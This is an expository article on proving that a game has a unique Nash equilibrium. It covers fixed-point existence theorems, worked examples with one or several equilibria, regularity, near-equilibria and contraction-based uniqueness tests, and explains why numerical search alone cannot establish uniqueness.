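# Proving that a game has a unique Nash equilibrium: structural conditions, and what simulation can and cannot show

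## Games, equilibria and the question of uniqueness

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome for one party, or *player*, depends on what others choose. Each player has a set of possible choices, often numbers such as outputs, prices or levels of effort. Each also has a *payoff function*, which assigns a value to every *profile*, a combination of one choice from each player. In a *non-cooperative* game, each player chooses alone and no binding agreements are possible. John Nash drew this distinction in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), where he contrasted the subject with the older theory of coalitions by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

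A player's *best response* is a choice that maximises that player's payoff given what the others are doing. The *best-response map* takes a profile and returns the profile made up of each player's best response to it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a fixed point of this map, meaning a profile that the map sends back to itself, so no player gains by deviating alone.

Modellers who compute an equilibrium usually want to call it *the* equilibrium, which requires showing that the game has at least one equilibrium and at most one. General existence theorems have been available since 1950, but they do not imply uniqueness.

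### At least one

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many options, has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's options, and payoffs become expected payoffs. In Nash's terms, one profile of strategies "counters" another if every player's strategy in it is a best response to the other profile. The profiles that counter a given one form a convex set, since any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, and limits of countering pairs are also countering pairs. Under those two conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a profile that counters itself, which is an equilibrium.

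The 1951 proof uses only Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a closed ball to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The theorem also holds for any shape that deforms smoothly into a ball. In Nash's map, each player adds weight to every option that would do better than the player's present mix, by the amount of the gain, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The map is continuous, and it leaves a profile unchanged exactly when no option offers any player a gain.

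For choices that vary continuously, the standard tool is a theorem that Gerard Debreu proved in 1952. As stated in Cachon and Netessine's *Game Theory in Supply Chain Analysis*, a game has at least one equilibrium without randomising if each player's choices form a closed, bounded, convex set and each payoff is continuous and quasi-concave in the player's own choice (roughly, it has a single peak). Glicksberg's *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952) extended Kakutani's result beyond finite-dimensional spaces, and so to games with a continuum of options. Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) allowed each player's constraints to depend on the others' choices, and proved existence first and uniqueness as a separate result.

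These fixed-point theorems show that at least one equilibrium exists, but they don't determine how many there are. For example, the identity map on a closed ball satisfies the conditions of Brouwer's theorem, and every point of the ball is a fixed point.

### One game, three answers

A two-player game small enough to solve by hand has one equilibrium, infinitely many or three, depending on a single parameter. Each player i chooses xᵢ ≥ 0 and receives

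uᵢ = a xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − d xᵢxⱼ,

where j is the other player. Activity brings in a per unit and has a rising cost xᵢ²/2, and each unit of the rival's activity takes d off the return. Player i's marginal payoff is a − xᵢ − d xⱼ, so the best response is max(0, a − d xⱼ). Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, studied this best response for players linked in a network, and pointed out that several economic models share it, among them competition in output between firms and private contributions to a local public good. Their payoffs differ, but the same best responses mean the same equilibria.

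Set a = 1 and let d be zero or positive. No best response ever exceeds 1, so capping choices at 1 changes nothing, and the existence theorem applies. To find every equilibrium, sort them by who is active. If both players are, then x₁ = 1 − d x₂ and x₂ = 1 − d x₁, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

(1 − d)(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

If both players are active and d is not 1, both must choose 1/(1 + d). If only one player is active, that player chooses 1, and zero is a best response to 1 only when d is at least 1. Both players choosing zero is never an equilibrium, because the best response to 0 is 1. There are no mixed equilibria, because each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own choice.

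| d | Equilibria (x₁, x₂) | Payoffs | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (2/3, 2/3) | 2/9 each | 4/3 |
| 1 | every pair of non-negative numbers summing to 1 | from 0 to 1/2, depending on the pair | 1 |
| 2 | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/18 each | 2/3 |
| 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1/2 for the active player, 0 for the other | 1 |

The number of equilibria changes with d because d changes how strongly each player responds to the other. Suppose player 1 chooses x, player 2 plays a best response to x, and player 1 then plays a best response to that. Player 1's equilibrium choices are the values of x that this process leaves unchanged. For d = 1/2, the process maps x to 1/2 + x/4, a line with slope 1/4 that meets the diagonal once, at 2/3. For d = 1, it maps every x between 0 and 1 to itself. For d = 2, it maps x to 0 up to x = 1/4, to 4x − 1 between 1/4 and 1/2, and to 1 from 1/2 onwards. The middle section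 is steep enough for the graph to meet the diagonal three times, at 0, 1/3 and 1.

The boundary at d = 1 agrees with a general result of Bramoullé and colleagues for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. They also proved that at the boundary the equilibria form a convex set and all have the same total activity, like the segment of pairs summing to 1 here. More links can lower the boundary. With six players in two groups of three, each linked to everyone in the opposite group, the boundary is d = 1/3. Above that value, the equal profile coexists with two other equilibria, in which one group plays 1 and the other plays 0.

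This is not visible in the individual payoffs. They are quadratic for every d, with the same curvature in the player's own choice, and each player has exactly one best response to anything the rival does. Cachon and Netessine point out more generally that quasi-concave payoffs can yield a unique best response without a unique equilibrium, because best-response curves may cross more than once.

A game can also have at most one equilibrium without having any. With d = −1, the players encourage each other to choose more, and each player's best response is 1 + xⱼ, one more than the other's choice. No pair of choices satisfies both conditions, so the game has no equilibrium. Debreu's theorem does not apply because choices have no upper limit. Capping choices at 10 creates a single equilibrium at (10, 10), which exists only because of the cap. Cachon and Netessine warn that the uniqueness methods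 they survey assume existence, which the modeller has to show separately.

### Marginal payoffs and their derivatives

Most uniqueness conditions concern two objects built from the payoffs. The *marginal-payoff map* F lists each player's own marginal payoff with the sign reversed. In the linear game,

F(x) = (x₁ + d x₂ − a, x₂ + d x₁ − a).

Player i would gain by doing a little less where Fᵢ is positive, and a little more where it is negative. So at an equilibrium, Fᵢ = 0 for every active player and Fᵢ ≥ 0 for every player at zero. When each player's payoff is concave in their own choice, any point that meets these conditions is an equilibrium. For example, with d = 2, F is (0, 1) at the point (1, 0). Player 1 cannot gain by changing, and player 2 could gain only by going below zero.

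*A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) puts these cases into one formula. A profile x* is an equilibrium exactly when F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible profile x, a condition called a variational inequality. The number of equilibria therefore depends only on F and the set of feasible profiles. The sign is reversed because the paper assumes that players minimise costs. Rosen's "pseudo-gradient" is the same list with its original sign and a positive weight on each player.

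The *game matrix* J is the matrix of derivatives of F. Its entry in row i and column j measures how player j's choice shifts player i's marginal payoff, again with the sign reversed. (Parise and Ozdaglar use the name "game Jacobian" for F itself, which invites confusion with J.) For the linear game J is the same at every profile:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 1 | d |
| F₂ | d | 1 |

In a nonlinear game the entries vary from profile to profile. The diagonal entries are the curvature of each player's payoff in that player's own choice, and a concavity check examines only these entries. They equal 1 in all three cases, while the off-diagonal entry changes from 1/2 to 1 to 2. The number of equilibria depends on how the off-diagonal entry compares with the diagonal.

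### What goes wrong with more than one

Without uniqueness, the theory no longer gives a single prediction. With d = 2, it leaves open whether total activity is 2/3 or 1, and which players are active. The players don't know which equilibrium to expect either. If each expects to be the only active one and plays 1, both get −3/2, worse than at any equilibrium. Cachon and Netessine describe this mismatch as one of the main problems with multiple equilibria, since players who choose simultaneously may pick strategies from different equilibria.

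Having more than one equilibrium does little harm in some games. In a two-person zero-sum game, as Nash noted in 1950, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. This is not true of games in general, or of the linear game at d = 1 and d = 2.

Multiple equilibria cause more trouble for comparisons across parameter values than for single predictions. Suppose a government subsidises player 2, so that player 2's return a rises from 1 to 1.2 while player 1's stays at 1. With d = 1/2 there is one equilibrium, and player 2's activity rises from 0.67 to 0.93. With d = 2 there are three equilibria, and the effect differs at each. If only player 2 is active, player 2's activity rises from 1 to 1.2. If only player 1 is active, player 2's activity stays at zero. If both are active, player 2's activity falls from 0.33 to 0.27, while player 1's rises from 0.33 to 0.47. An analyst whose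 solver returned only one of these equilibria would conclude that the subsidy works, does nothing or backfires, depending on which one it was, and the payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

The same thing happens in models that economists fit to data. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, studied two firms that decide, at random moments, whether to enter or leave a market. Where they found several equilibria, the long-run share of time with both firms in the market differed between equilibria by 0.128 in the median case, and the share of time that a particular firm was active differed by 0.811. They also showed that an estimation method that assumes uniqueness can settle on an equilibrium that small disturbances would upset, even when a stable one generated the data.

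### Two ways to claim uniqueness

One way to establish uniqueness is to prove a theorem about the structure of the model. Sometimes the proof works by direct elimination, as in the linear game above. Nash did this in 1951 for a simplified three-man poker game, eliminating strategies one by one until he was left with a small system of equations that had only one solution in the permitted range. For much more complex games, he expected that only approximate computation might be feasible.

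The other way is to solve the model numerically from many starting points and report that every run ended at the same equilibrium. This supports a weaker conclusion. The search can show that at least one equilibrium exists, up to rounding error, and finding a second refutes uniqueness. But it cannot by itself show that there is at most one, because an equilibrium that no run reached may still exist. Even in the linear game with d = 2, solving F(x) = 0 finds only (1/3, 1/3) and misses the other two equilibria, where one component of F is positive.

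Blevins and Jeong used both approaches in the same model, so the two can be compared. Their search covered 100 million combinations of parameters, with at least 5,000 starting values for each. It found a single equilibrium in 96.69% of cases and three in 3.30%. The share with more than one equilibrium rose to 16% where the market could profitably sustain one firm but not two, firms discounted the future at ordinary rates, and moves were not too rare. Blevins and Jeong state that "unique" in these figures means only that the search found one equilibrium, and that even a thorough search may miss others.

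Their general theorem gives a condition, checkable from the parameters, under which exactly one equilibrium exists. The condition held in 1.0% of the cases where the search had found just one. The other 99% may still have a unique equilibrium, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the search is good but incomplete evidence that they do. When the bound was relaxed, the search found no counterexample at twice the proven value and the first one at 2.2 times, which gives a sense of how much slack the theorem has.

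Many published claims are narrower than "exactly one equilibrium". Authors often report a unique *non-degenerate* equilibrium, having excluded a zero-effort equilibrium in which nobody does anything because nobody else does. The scope of such a claim depends on which equilibria "non-degenerate" excludes.

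## What "non-degenerate" means

When a paper reports a unique "non-degenerate" equilibrium, the word can have either of two meanings. In mathematics, an equilibrium is non-degenerate, or *regular*, when the derivatives of the payoffs at that point are enough to show that no other equilibrium is nearby. Modellers often use the same word, or "non-trivial", for any equilibrium other than the zero-effort one. An equilibrium can have either property without the other, and neither implies that it is the only equilibrium.

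### Regular equilibria

Suppose each player chooses a number xᵢ ≥ 0. A regular equilibrium meets two conditions:

1. Strike out of the game matrix J the rows and columns of all players who choose zero. The matrix that remains has a non-zero determinant.
2. Every player who chooses zero has Fᵢ > 0, so a small step up from zero would lower that player's payoff. This condition is *strict complementarity*. An equilibrium in general only needs Fᵢ ≥ 0 at zero.

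Together these conditions rule out other equilibria close by. At any nearby equilibrium, each Fᵢ is only slightly different, so the players who had Fᵢ > 0 still do, and they must still choose zero. The active players still choose more than zero, so each of them must have Fᵢ = 0. Any nearby equilibrium therefore solves a system with as many equations as unknowns. Because the determinant is not zero, the inverse function theorem implies that this system has only one solution near the original equilibrium.

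A small change in the payoffs shifts the equations slightly. The implicit function theorem then gives exactly one solution near the old one, and that solution is an equilibrium as long as each payoff is concave in the player's own choice. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014) proves both results for players with smooth payoffs and no limits on their choices. The theorems concern local equilibria, in which no player gains from a small deviation.

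In the linear game, J has determinant 1 − d². With d = 2 this is −3, so (1/3, 1/3) is regular. At (1, 0) the remaining matrix is the single number 1, and F₂ = 1, so (1, 0) is regular, and so is (0, 1). The game has no other equilibria.

With d = 1 the determinant is zero, and the equilibria form a line segment. If player 2's return rises from 1 to 1.01, the game has a single equilibrium, at (0, 1.01). Ratliff and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which two people heat adjoining rooms and each one's best response is to copy the other, so every matching pair of choices is an equilibrium. An extra cost to one of them, however small, leaves the game with no equilibrium.

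Strict complementarity matters even when the determinants are nonzero. If d is still 2 and player 1's return is still 1, but player 2's return is 2, then (1, 0) is an equilibrium with F₂ = 0, so strict complementarity fails. If player 2's return rises slightly, this equilibrium disappears. If the return falls to 1.97, (1, 0) remains and a second equilibrium appears at (0.98, 0.01).

A unique equilibrium need not be regular either. With d = 1/2 and returns of 1 and 1/2, the only equilibrium is (1, 0), and again F₂ = 0. This equilibrium persists under small changes. Player 2's activity is zero until player 2's return a₂ reaches 1/2 and then grows as (4/3)(a₂ − 1/2), so the equilibrium moves continuously but with a kink. For network games, Parise and Ozdaglar prove that the unique equilibrium moves continuously with the parameters, but they need further conditions to show that it moves smoothly.

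### Generic local uniqueness

Degenerate equilibria are rare in the sense that having none is a *generic* property, meaning one that holds on an open and dense set of games. If a game has no degenerate equilibria, a small enough change in payoffs cannot create one. If it has some, an arbitrarily small change can remove them all.

For finite games, regularity requires, among other things, that every option a player leaves unused does strictly worse than the ones in use. John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that all equilibria of a generic finite game are regular, and such a game has an odd number of them. *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) uses Harsanyi's result to study randomisation. A regular equilibrium can never have exactly one player randomising, because that player would have to be indifferent between several options while everyone else plays a fixed one, and only a coincidence in the payoffs produces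 such a tie.

These theorems concern generic payoff functions of a given kind. The formula in a particular model can fall outside the generic set, so regularity still needs checking in each model. An entire narrower class of games can too, so a genericity result for all games does not automatically carry over to that class. Two-player zero-sum games therefore needed their own proof, which *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* (2020) supplied for smooth payoffs.

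The gap between local and global uniqueness is especially clear in games with shared constraints, where one player's choice limits what the others may do. If two firms share a capacity of 1, many ways of splitting it can be equilibria, because neither firm can expand alone. Rosen's remedy in 1965 was to consider only *normalised* equilibria. Each player gets a fixed positive weight, and the shadow prices that the players place on the same constraint must be equal after weighting. (A shadow price is the payoff a player would gain per unit if the constraint were loosened.)

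Shikhman (2022), in *On Local Uniqueness of Normalized Nash Equilibria*, extended regularity to this setting. His version of nondegeneracy has three parts:

- The gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent.
- Every binding constraint has a positive shadow price.
- The derivative matrix is nonsingular along the directions that keep those constraints binding.

He proved that generically every normalised equilibrium meets these conditions, and that any equilibrium that meets them is locally unique. Intuitively, with N players and k binding shared constraints, the equilibria generically form a set of dimension (N − 1)k, and normalisation adds exactly that many equations.

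Shikhman gives a game in which three such equilibria coexist. Player 1 receives x₁ − x₁x₂ and player 2 receives x₂ − x₁x₂/2, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁. Both players want to expand as far as the constraints allow, so every split of the full capacity that gives player 1 at least half is an equilibrium. With equal weights, the normalised equilibria are (1, 0), (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2). All three are nondegenerate and survive any sufficiently small change in the payoffs. Rosen's condition for global uniqueness fails for every choice of weights. But if player 1's weight is at least one and a half times player 2's, only (1, 0) remains, so global uniqueness can hold even where his condition fails.

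"Locally unique" therefore means that no other equilibrium lies within some distance, which may be very small. Other equilibria may exist farther away, and no genericity theorem rules them out. *Well-posed Ky Fan's point, quasi-variational inequality and Nash equilibrium problems* notes that uniqueness is generic for minimisation problems but not for Nash equilibria. When a single decision-maker has two equally good optima, a slight tilt of the payoff toward one means the other is no longer optimal. In a game with two equilibria, a slight tilt of the payoffs usually leaves both intact, because each requires only that no player can gain by deviating from it.

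### Equilibria in which nobody acts

A two-player game shows why a zero-effort equilibrium can escape notice. Each player chooses xᵢ ≥ 0 and receives

uᵢ = xᵢ√xⱼ − xᵢ²/2.

The marginal payoff is √xⱼ − xᵢ, so the best response is √xⱼ. At an equilibrium, x₁ = √x₂ and x₂ = √x₁, so x₁ = x₁^(1/4). The only solutions are 0 and 1, so the equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The equilibrium at (0, 0) is a real outcome of the game, because a player who moves alone from 0 to x loses x²/2 and gains nothing. Both players would receive 1/2 at (1, 1), but neither can reach that point alone.

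*Best-response iteration*, which repeatedly replaces each player's choice with the best response to the other's, never reaches (0, 0) if both players start with positive choices. Starting from (0.01, 0.01), each player's choice goes through 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, 0.75 and 0.87 as it approaches 1. If both players start at 10⁻³⁰⁰, close to the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can store, they come within 1% of (1, 1) after 17 rounds. When both players update at once, a run ends at (0, 0) only if it starts there, because if only one player starts at zero, the zero passes back and forth between them and the run never settles.

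We can prove the pattern by taking logarithms. Let yᵢ = ln xᵢ. The best response √xⱼ becomes yⱼ/2, so one round of best responses halves the distance between any two profiles, measured by the larger of the two differences in y. The map is therefore a contraction. A round leaves every equilibrium unchanged, so the distance between any two equilibria with positive choices must equal half of itself, which means it is zero. Hence (1, 1) is the only *positive equilibrium*, meaning one in which every player's choice is above zero. The argument does not cover (0, 0), because zero has no logarithm.

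The zero-effort equilibrium of this game is also not regular. At (0, 0) both components of F are 0, so strict complementarity fails, and the slope of the square root there is infinite. Small changes in payoffs can remove this equilibrium or add another near it. If each unit of activity earns a subsidy of 0.1, the best response becomes √xⱼ + 0.1, and (0, 0) is no longer an equilibrium. If each unit instead costs an extra 0.1, the best response becomes √xⱼ − 0.1, or zero if that is negative. Then (0, 0) is a regular equilibrium, since F is (0.1, 0.1) there, but a second positive equilibrium appears close to it. The same happens for any extra cost below 1/4, however small.

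| Game | All equilibria | Positive equilibria | Regular equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, d = 1/2 | (2/3, 2/3) | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, d = 2 | (1/3, 1/3), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Square-root | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Square-root, extra cost 0.1 | (0, 0), (0.013, 0.013), (0.787, 0.787) | 2 | 3 |

A uniqueness claim therefore has to name the set of profiles over which it holds. In the square-root game, (1, 1) is the unique positive equilibrium but not the unique equilibrium. The word "non-trivial" is too vague to specify the set. The linear game with d = 2 has three equilibria in which at least one player acts, including one in which every player acts, and an author could call any of the three non-trivial.

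### Near-equilibria

Numerical solvers rarely find an exact equilibrium and instead stop at an *ε-equilibrium*, a profile at which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Payoffs estimated by simulation also contain errors. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that a small error in the payoffs can add or remove equilibria. But if every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one, each true equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated game, because each of the two payoffs in any comparison is off by at most ε. A complete search for 2ε-equilibria of the estimated game would therefore find every true equilibrium, though it might also return profiles that are not near any true equilibrium.

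A game is *well-posed* in Tikhonov's sense if it has a unique equilibrium and every sequence of ε-equilibria converges to it as ε shrinks to zero. This rules out ε-equilibria that stay far from the exact equilibrium however small ε becomes. Hadamard's version uses exact equilibria of games that converge to the original one instead of ε-equilibria.

With continuous payoffs and closed, bounded choice sets, a unique equilibrium is well-posed in Tikhonov's sense. This is because limits of near-equilibria are themselves equilibria, a result that Lignola and Morgan (2026) give in a general form in *Approximations in Multi-Leader-Multi-Follower Games via Variational Inequalities*. If a sequence of near-equilibria stayed away from the unique equilibrium, a subsequence would converge to a second equilibrium.

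The argument fails when the set of profiles is missing part of its boundary. In the square-root game, (1, 1) is the only positive equilibrium, but at (0.0001, 0.0001) each player can gain less than 0.00005 by deviating. Such near-equilibria approach (0, 0), which is excluded because it isn't positive. A solver with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept (0.0001, 0.0001) as a positive equilibrium.

The same problem can arise at large values when choices have no upper limit. Suppose each player's best response is x − x/(1 + x²) when the other chooses x, and each player's payoff is minus half the squared distance between their choice and that best response. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), yet at (100, 100) each player could gain only 0.00005 by deviating. Models with unbounded choices therefore need a separate argument, and *On the Tikhonov well-posedness of concave games and Cournot oligopoly games*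 (2002) provides one for firms that compete in output.

Well-posedness also concerns only the limit as ε goes to 0, and doesn't specify how small ε must be for an ε-equilibrium to be close to the true equilibrium. In the linear game with d between 0 and 1, each player's choice in an ε-equilibrium can be as far as √(2ε)/(1 − d) from the true equilibrium. For d = 1/2 and ε = 0.0001, this distance is at most 0.03. For d = 0.99, the unique equilibrium is about (0.50, 0.50), where each player receives 0.13. At (1.0025, 0.0025), neither player could gain more than 0.000013 by deviating, but player 1 receives 0.50 and player 2 almost nothing.

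## Best responses that shrink differences

The argument that ruled out a second positive equilibrium in the square-root game is a case of a general theorem, which Stefan Banach proved in 1922. Take a closed set of profiles and a best-response map B that sends the set into itself. Suppose that some number k below 1 satisfies

‖B(x) − B(y)‖ ≤ k‖x − y‖

for every pair of profiles x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. Then B is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point x*, and best-response iteration converges to x* from every starting profile.

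To prove uniqueness, suppose x and y are both equilibria. Then B(x) = x and B(y) = y, so ‖x − y‖ = ‖B(x) − B(y)‖ ≤ k‖x − y‖. Since k is below 1, ‖x − y‖ must be zero, so x = y.

An equilibrium exists because each step of the iteration is at most k times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite length and the iteration converges to a point that B leaves unchanged. Hogan, in *A New Sufficient Condition for Uniqueness in Continuous Games*, points out that this argument, unlike those based on Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem, needs no upper limit on choices. In the linear game with d = −1/2, for example, each player's best response is 1 + xⱼ/2. Debreu's theorem does not apply because choices have no cap, but k = 1/2, so the game has exactly one equilibrium, at (2, 2).

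Two error bounds come with the theorem. After n rounds from a starting profile x₀, the run is within kⁿ‖x₀ − x*‖ of the equilibrium. And for any profile x at all,

‖x − x*‖ ≤ ‖x − B(x)‖ / (1 − k),

because the distance from x to x* is at most the distance from x to B(x) plus the distance from B(x) to x*, and the latter is at most k‖x − x*‖. The second bound turns a solver's stopping rule into a guarantee: with k = 1/2, a profile that moves by only 10⁻⁶ in the next round is within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the equilibrium. It is also the source of the earlier bound √(2ε)/(1 − d) for the linear game, where a player who can gain at most ε is within √(2ε) of a best response, and k = d.

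The factor k generally has to be the same for every pair of profiles. Suppose each of two players has the best response √(1 + xⱼ²), where xⱼ is the other player's choice. The slope is always below 1 in absolute value, so each round brings any two profiles closer together. But the slope approaches 1 as choices grow, so no single k below 1 works for all profiles. The game has no equilibrium, because x₁² = 1 + x₂² and x₂² = 1 + x₁² cannot both hold. If the set of profiles is closed and bounded, shrinking every distance is enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium, even without a common factor.

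### From payoffs to slopes

Best responses often have no formula, but their slopes do. At a best response inside the permitted range, player i's marginal payoff is zero. If rival j does slightly more, that marginal payoff shifts by ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and player i moves until the curvature ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ² brings it back to zero. The slope is therefore

sᵢⱼ = −(∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) / (∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ²) = −Jᵢⱼ/Jᵢᵢ,

where J is the game matrix. For a player stuck at a limit such as zero, the slope is 0.

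The simplest test is whether, at every profile, the absolute slopes of each player's best response sum to at most a constant k < 1. If they do, B is a contraction with factor k, where distance is the largest difference in any one player's choice. When no rival moves by more than one unit, no player responds by more than k units. In terms of J, each diagonal entry must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, a property called diagonal dominance. Cachon and Netessine note that column sums of the slopes work too. They call contraction the most restrictive of the methods they survey, but also the most frequently used because it is the easiest to verify.

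In the linear game with d ≥ 0, the row sum is d, so the test succeeds for every d below 1. These are exactly the values of d for which the game has one equilibrium for every a. The test can be just as easy to apply to price competition. Accinelli and Sánchez Carrera (2007), in *Unicidad del equilibrio de Nash-Cournot bajo correspondencias contractivas de mejor respuesta*, apply it to Hotelling's model, in which two firms at opposite ends of a street sell the same good, which costs each firm c per unit, and customers pay t per unit of distance travelled. While both firms keep some customers, each firm's best price is (rival's price + c + t)/2. The slope is 1/2, so the only equilibrium price in that range is c + t.

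Cachon and Netessine use the same reasoning for two retailers who order stock before they know demand, when customers who find one shop empty try the other. An extra unit on the rival's shelf takes a customer from a retailer only when the rival would otherwise have run out. The retailer therefore cuts its order by less than one unit in response, so the slope of its best response lies between −1 and 0.

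A lower bound on curvature can replace the exact second derivative. In *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026), consumer i maximises zxᵢ − hᵢ(xᵢ), where z depends on what other consumers do. If the curvature of hᵢ is at least μᵢ, the consumer's choice moves by at most 1/μᵢ per unit of z. Under the paper's condition, the best-response map is a contraction in the same metric at every price vector, so each price vector has exactly one equilibrium.

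Whether best responses shrink differences can depend on how distance is measured. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) studies people who respond to an exposure, a number that summarises their peers' choices. Its theorem says the equilibrium is unique if the slope of the response to exposure, times the slope of exposure with respect to peers' choices, is below 1. The theorem allows any measure of distance, but the last step of its proof requires distance to be the largest change in any one person's choice. The theorem is false for straight-line distance. Suppose three people choose numbers between 0 and 10, each person's exposure is the sum of the other two choices divided by √2, and each person's best response is 0.9 times exposure, capped at 10. When choices change, each person's exposure changes by no more than the straight-line distance between the old and new choices, so the product of the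 two slopes is 0.9. But everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 10 are both equilibria.

### Weights and the spectral radius

The row-sum condition can fail just because players' choices are measured in different units. Suppose player 1's best response is 1 + 3x₂ and player 2's is 1 + 0.1x₁. The profiles (0, 0) and (0, 1) are one unit apart, but one round of best responses moves them to (1, 1) and (4, 1), which are three units apart. If we divide differences in player 1's choice by √30 (about 5.5) before comparing them with differences in player 2's, each round shrinks the distance to at most 0.55 times its previous value. Starting from (0, 0), the iteration goes through (1, 1), (4, 1.1), (4.3, 1.4) and (5.2, 1.43) and converges to the equilibrium, about (5.71, 1.57).

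For any number of players, let M be the matrix whose entry Mᵢⱼ is the largest absolute slope of player i's best response with respect to player j, with zeros on the diagonal. B is a contraction if there are positive weights wᵢ for which

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ < wᵢ for every player i.

Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, prove that such weights exist exactly when the *spectral radius* of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. They also show that the row sums of I + M + M² + M³ + ⋯, where I is the identity matrix, can serve as the weights. Mⁿ bounds the effect of one player's change on another through n successive responses, and these indirect effects die out geometrically when the spectral radius is below 1.

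The absolute values are there for a reason. Cachon and Netessine state the test for the matrix of slopes with their signs, which is correct when best responses are linear and choices have no limits. With limits, slopes of opposite sign can cancel on paper but not in the game. Consider three players with the best responses

x₁ = max(0, 1 − 2x₂ + 2x₃), x₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x₁), x₃ = max(0, 0.1 − 2x₁).

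The game has three equilibria: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0.1) and (1/3, 1/3, 0). But if we compute the slopes from the second derivatives and ignore the floor at zero, every eigenvalue of the signed matrix is 0, the best possible result. Players 1 and 2 strongly discourage each other. Player 3's influence offsets this only while player 3 is active, and player 3 is inactive in two of the three equilibria. With absolute values, the spectral radius is about 2.8, and the test correctly fails to certify uniqueness.

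### Two players, and players added one at a time

For two players, the spectral radius of M is √(M₁₂M₂₁), so only the product of the slopes has to be below 1. Slopes of 3 and 0.1 meet this condition because their product is 0.3. Uniqueness also follows directly, because applying the two best responses in succession gives a combined response whose slope is at most the product of the two slopes. If that product is below 1, the combined response has only one fixed point.

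When the product of the best responses' largest absolute slopes is exactly 1, a game can have no equilibrium, one equilibrium or infinitely many. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2017) give an example of each in *Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Weighted Potential Games*, using games with unbounded choices and a *potential*, a single function that both players in effect maximise. They also give an example where the product exceeds 1. Its payoffs are −exp(x₁²) + 3x₁x₂ and −x₂²/2 + 3x₁x₂, and it has equilibria at (0, 0) and at about (1.23, 3.68) and (−1.23, −3.68). The product of the slopes is 4.5 at (0, 0) and about 0.25 at the other two.

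Their main theorem shows that the game also has exactly one equilibrium in the opposite case, where the product stays above some number greater than 1 at every profile and the slopes are bounded. The proof applies Banach's theorem to a different map with the same fixed points. For example, in the linear game with d = 2 and no floor at zero, the combined response is 4x − 1, which moves away from its fixed point at 1/3. The map (4/3)x − (1/3)(4x − 1) has the same fixed point and sends every x to it in one step. So (1/3, 1/3) is the only equilibrium when choices can be negative, and the floor creates the other two.

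Hogan starts by noting that convergence requires the combined response to have a slope between −1 and 1, while uniqueness requires only an upper limit on the slope. If the slope is always below some fixed number less than 1, the graph crosses the diagonal exactly once, however steeply it falls. Two players whose slopes have opposite signs therefore always have a unique equilibrium. For example, suppose player 1's best response is 3x₂, capped at 10, and player 2's is 2 − x₁, or zero if that is negative. The only equilibrium is (1.5, 0.5), but best-response iteration from (0, 0) goes to (0, 2), (6, 2), (6, 0) and back to (0, 0), and repeats this cycle forever.

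Hogan extends the idea to more players by adding them one at a time:

1. Fix the choices of players 3 to n, and show that players 1 and 2 have a single equilibrium between them, whatever the others do.
2. Treat that two-player equilibrium as a response to player 3, and combine it with player 3's own best response. If the slope of this combination stays below a fixed number less than 1, the first three players have a single equilibrium.
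3. Continue until every player is in.

The slope at step m is 1 − Dₘ/Dₘ₋₁, where Dₘ is the determinant of the first m rows and columns of I − S, and S is the signed matrix of slopes. The equilibrium is unique if all these determinants are positive by a fixed margin for some ordering of the players. Any game that passes the row-sum test also passes this one. The slopes must be those of the actual best responses, including the zero slopes where a best response is at a limit. In the three-player example above, the order 1, 3, 2 gives determinants of 1, 5 and 1 if we ignore the floor, but the last becomes −3 once player 3 drops to zero.

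The two-player product test also works when a modeller knows only one player's payoff. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best–Response Maps*, consider a player 1 who knows their own costs and can observe or simulate how player 2 reacts, as a self-driving car might with another driver. Both choice sets are closed, bounded and convex. Player 1's cost has curvature at least μ, and one unit of player 2's choice shifts player 1's marginal cost by at most L₁₂. Player 2's payoff can take any form, as long as player 2 has a single best response that moves by at most L₂ per unit of player 1's choice. If μ > L₁₂L₂, there is exactly one equilibrium. The paper states a Lipschitz condition (a limit on the rate of change) only for player 2's response, but player 1's cost function limits the slope of player 1's response to L₁₂/μ, so the requirement is again that the product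 of the two slope limits be below 1.

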